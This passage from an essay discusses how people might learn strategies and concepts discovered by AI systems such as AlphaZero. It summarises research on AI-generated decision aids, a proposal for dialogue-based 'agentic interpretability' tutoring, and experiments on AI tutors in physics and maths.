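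Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), studied how to present such strategies. People found an earlier kind of automatically generated decision aid tedious to follow and understood step-by-step instructions in ordinary language more easily. These instructions helped people make better choices when planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage. Whether people can learn a strategy therefore depends partly on how it is presented, so a filter that tests each strategy in only one form could reject a good one.

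These experiments are better evidence of human learning than the grandmaster study because they compare groups of people who had different training. But the tasks are small enough for a computer to work out a nearly ideal strategy that accounts for the effort of thinking. In chess, nobody knows how much time calculating one more line takes a grandmaster or how many errors it adds, and the answer probably varies with the position. If the estimate is wrong, the search will return strategies that don't suit real grandmasters.

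A student network adds little in the small tasks, because the penalty on thinking already excludes strategies that are too demanding. In chess, researchers could combine the student network with such a penalty by allowing the student a short search and penalising it for every line it examines. The filter would then favour concepts that reduce calculation, which is closer to what a human player needs.

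### Teaching by dialogue

All the routes so far give every learner much the same material, whereas a human coach would ask questions, notice what the pupil has misunderstood and choose the next example accordingly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people this way. The model would hold a conversation, keep track of what the person knows, and offer help without being asked. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.

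One of the paper's examples is an imagined AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduces a new concept under an invented name, and designs puzzles to fill the gap while the player asks questions. The invented name lets both sides refer to an idea that has no word in chess. This is a proposal, and the paper includes no test of it on people.

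Kim and colleagues suggest testing learners by showing them new positions and asking whether the concept applies. With a concept vector, researchers could calculate the right answer for each position. As a control, the test would also need similar-looking positions that don't fit the concept. Where no right answer is available, they suggest checking whether the player's Elo rating rises. That would be slow, because a player who gained 20 points would score only about 53% against opponents who used to be their equals. If half the games were draws, researchers would need about 1,200 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

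Another difficulty is that the teacher may not be able to explain its strategy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain why they do well or badly. AlphaZero can't produce language, so a language model would have to infer the reasons for its moves and could give a convincing but wrong explanation. The player would be unlikely to notice the error, because the idea is supposed to be new.

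Experiments with ordinary school subjects give some idea of how dialogue with an AI affects learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that physics students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class, and in less time. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested AI help with maths practice on nearly a thousand high-school students. A plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students without any AI.

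Both tutors used solutions that teachers had written, and nobody can write such solutions for an unnamed AlphaZero concept. The maths experiment also shows why a player's success during a conversation does not prove that they have learned.

Kim and colleagues expect human tests to be expensive and hard to repeat, because every conversation is different. They therefore suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing the method. The language model would then serve as a student network, which again raises the question of whether its progress predicts a person's. A human trial could start with concepts that the student network has already learned. One group of players would study AlphaZero's solutions without a tutor, and another would study the same solutions for the same amount of time with a tutor they could question. Both groups would then solve new positions without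 help.
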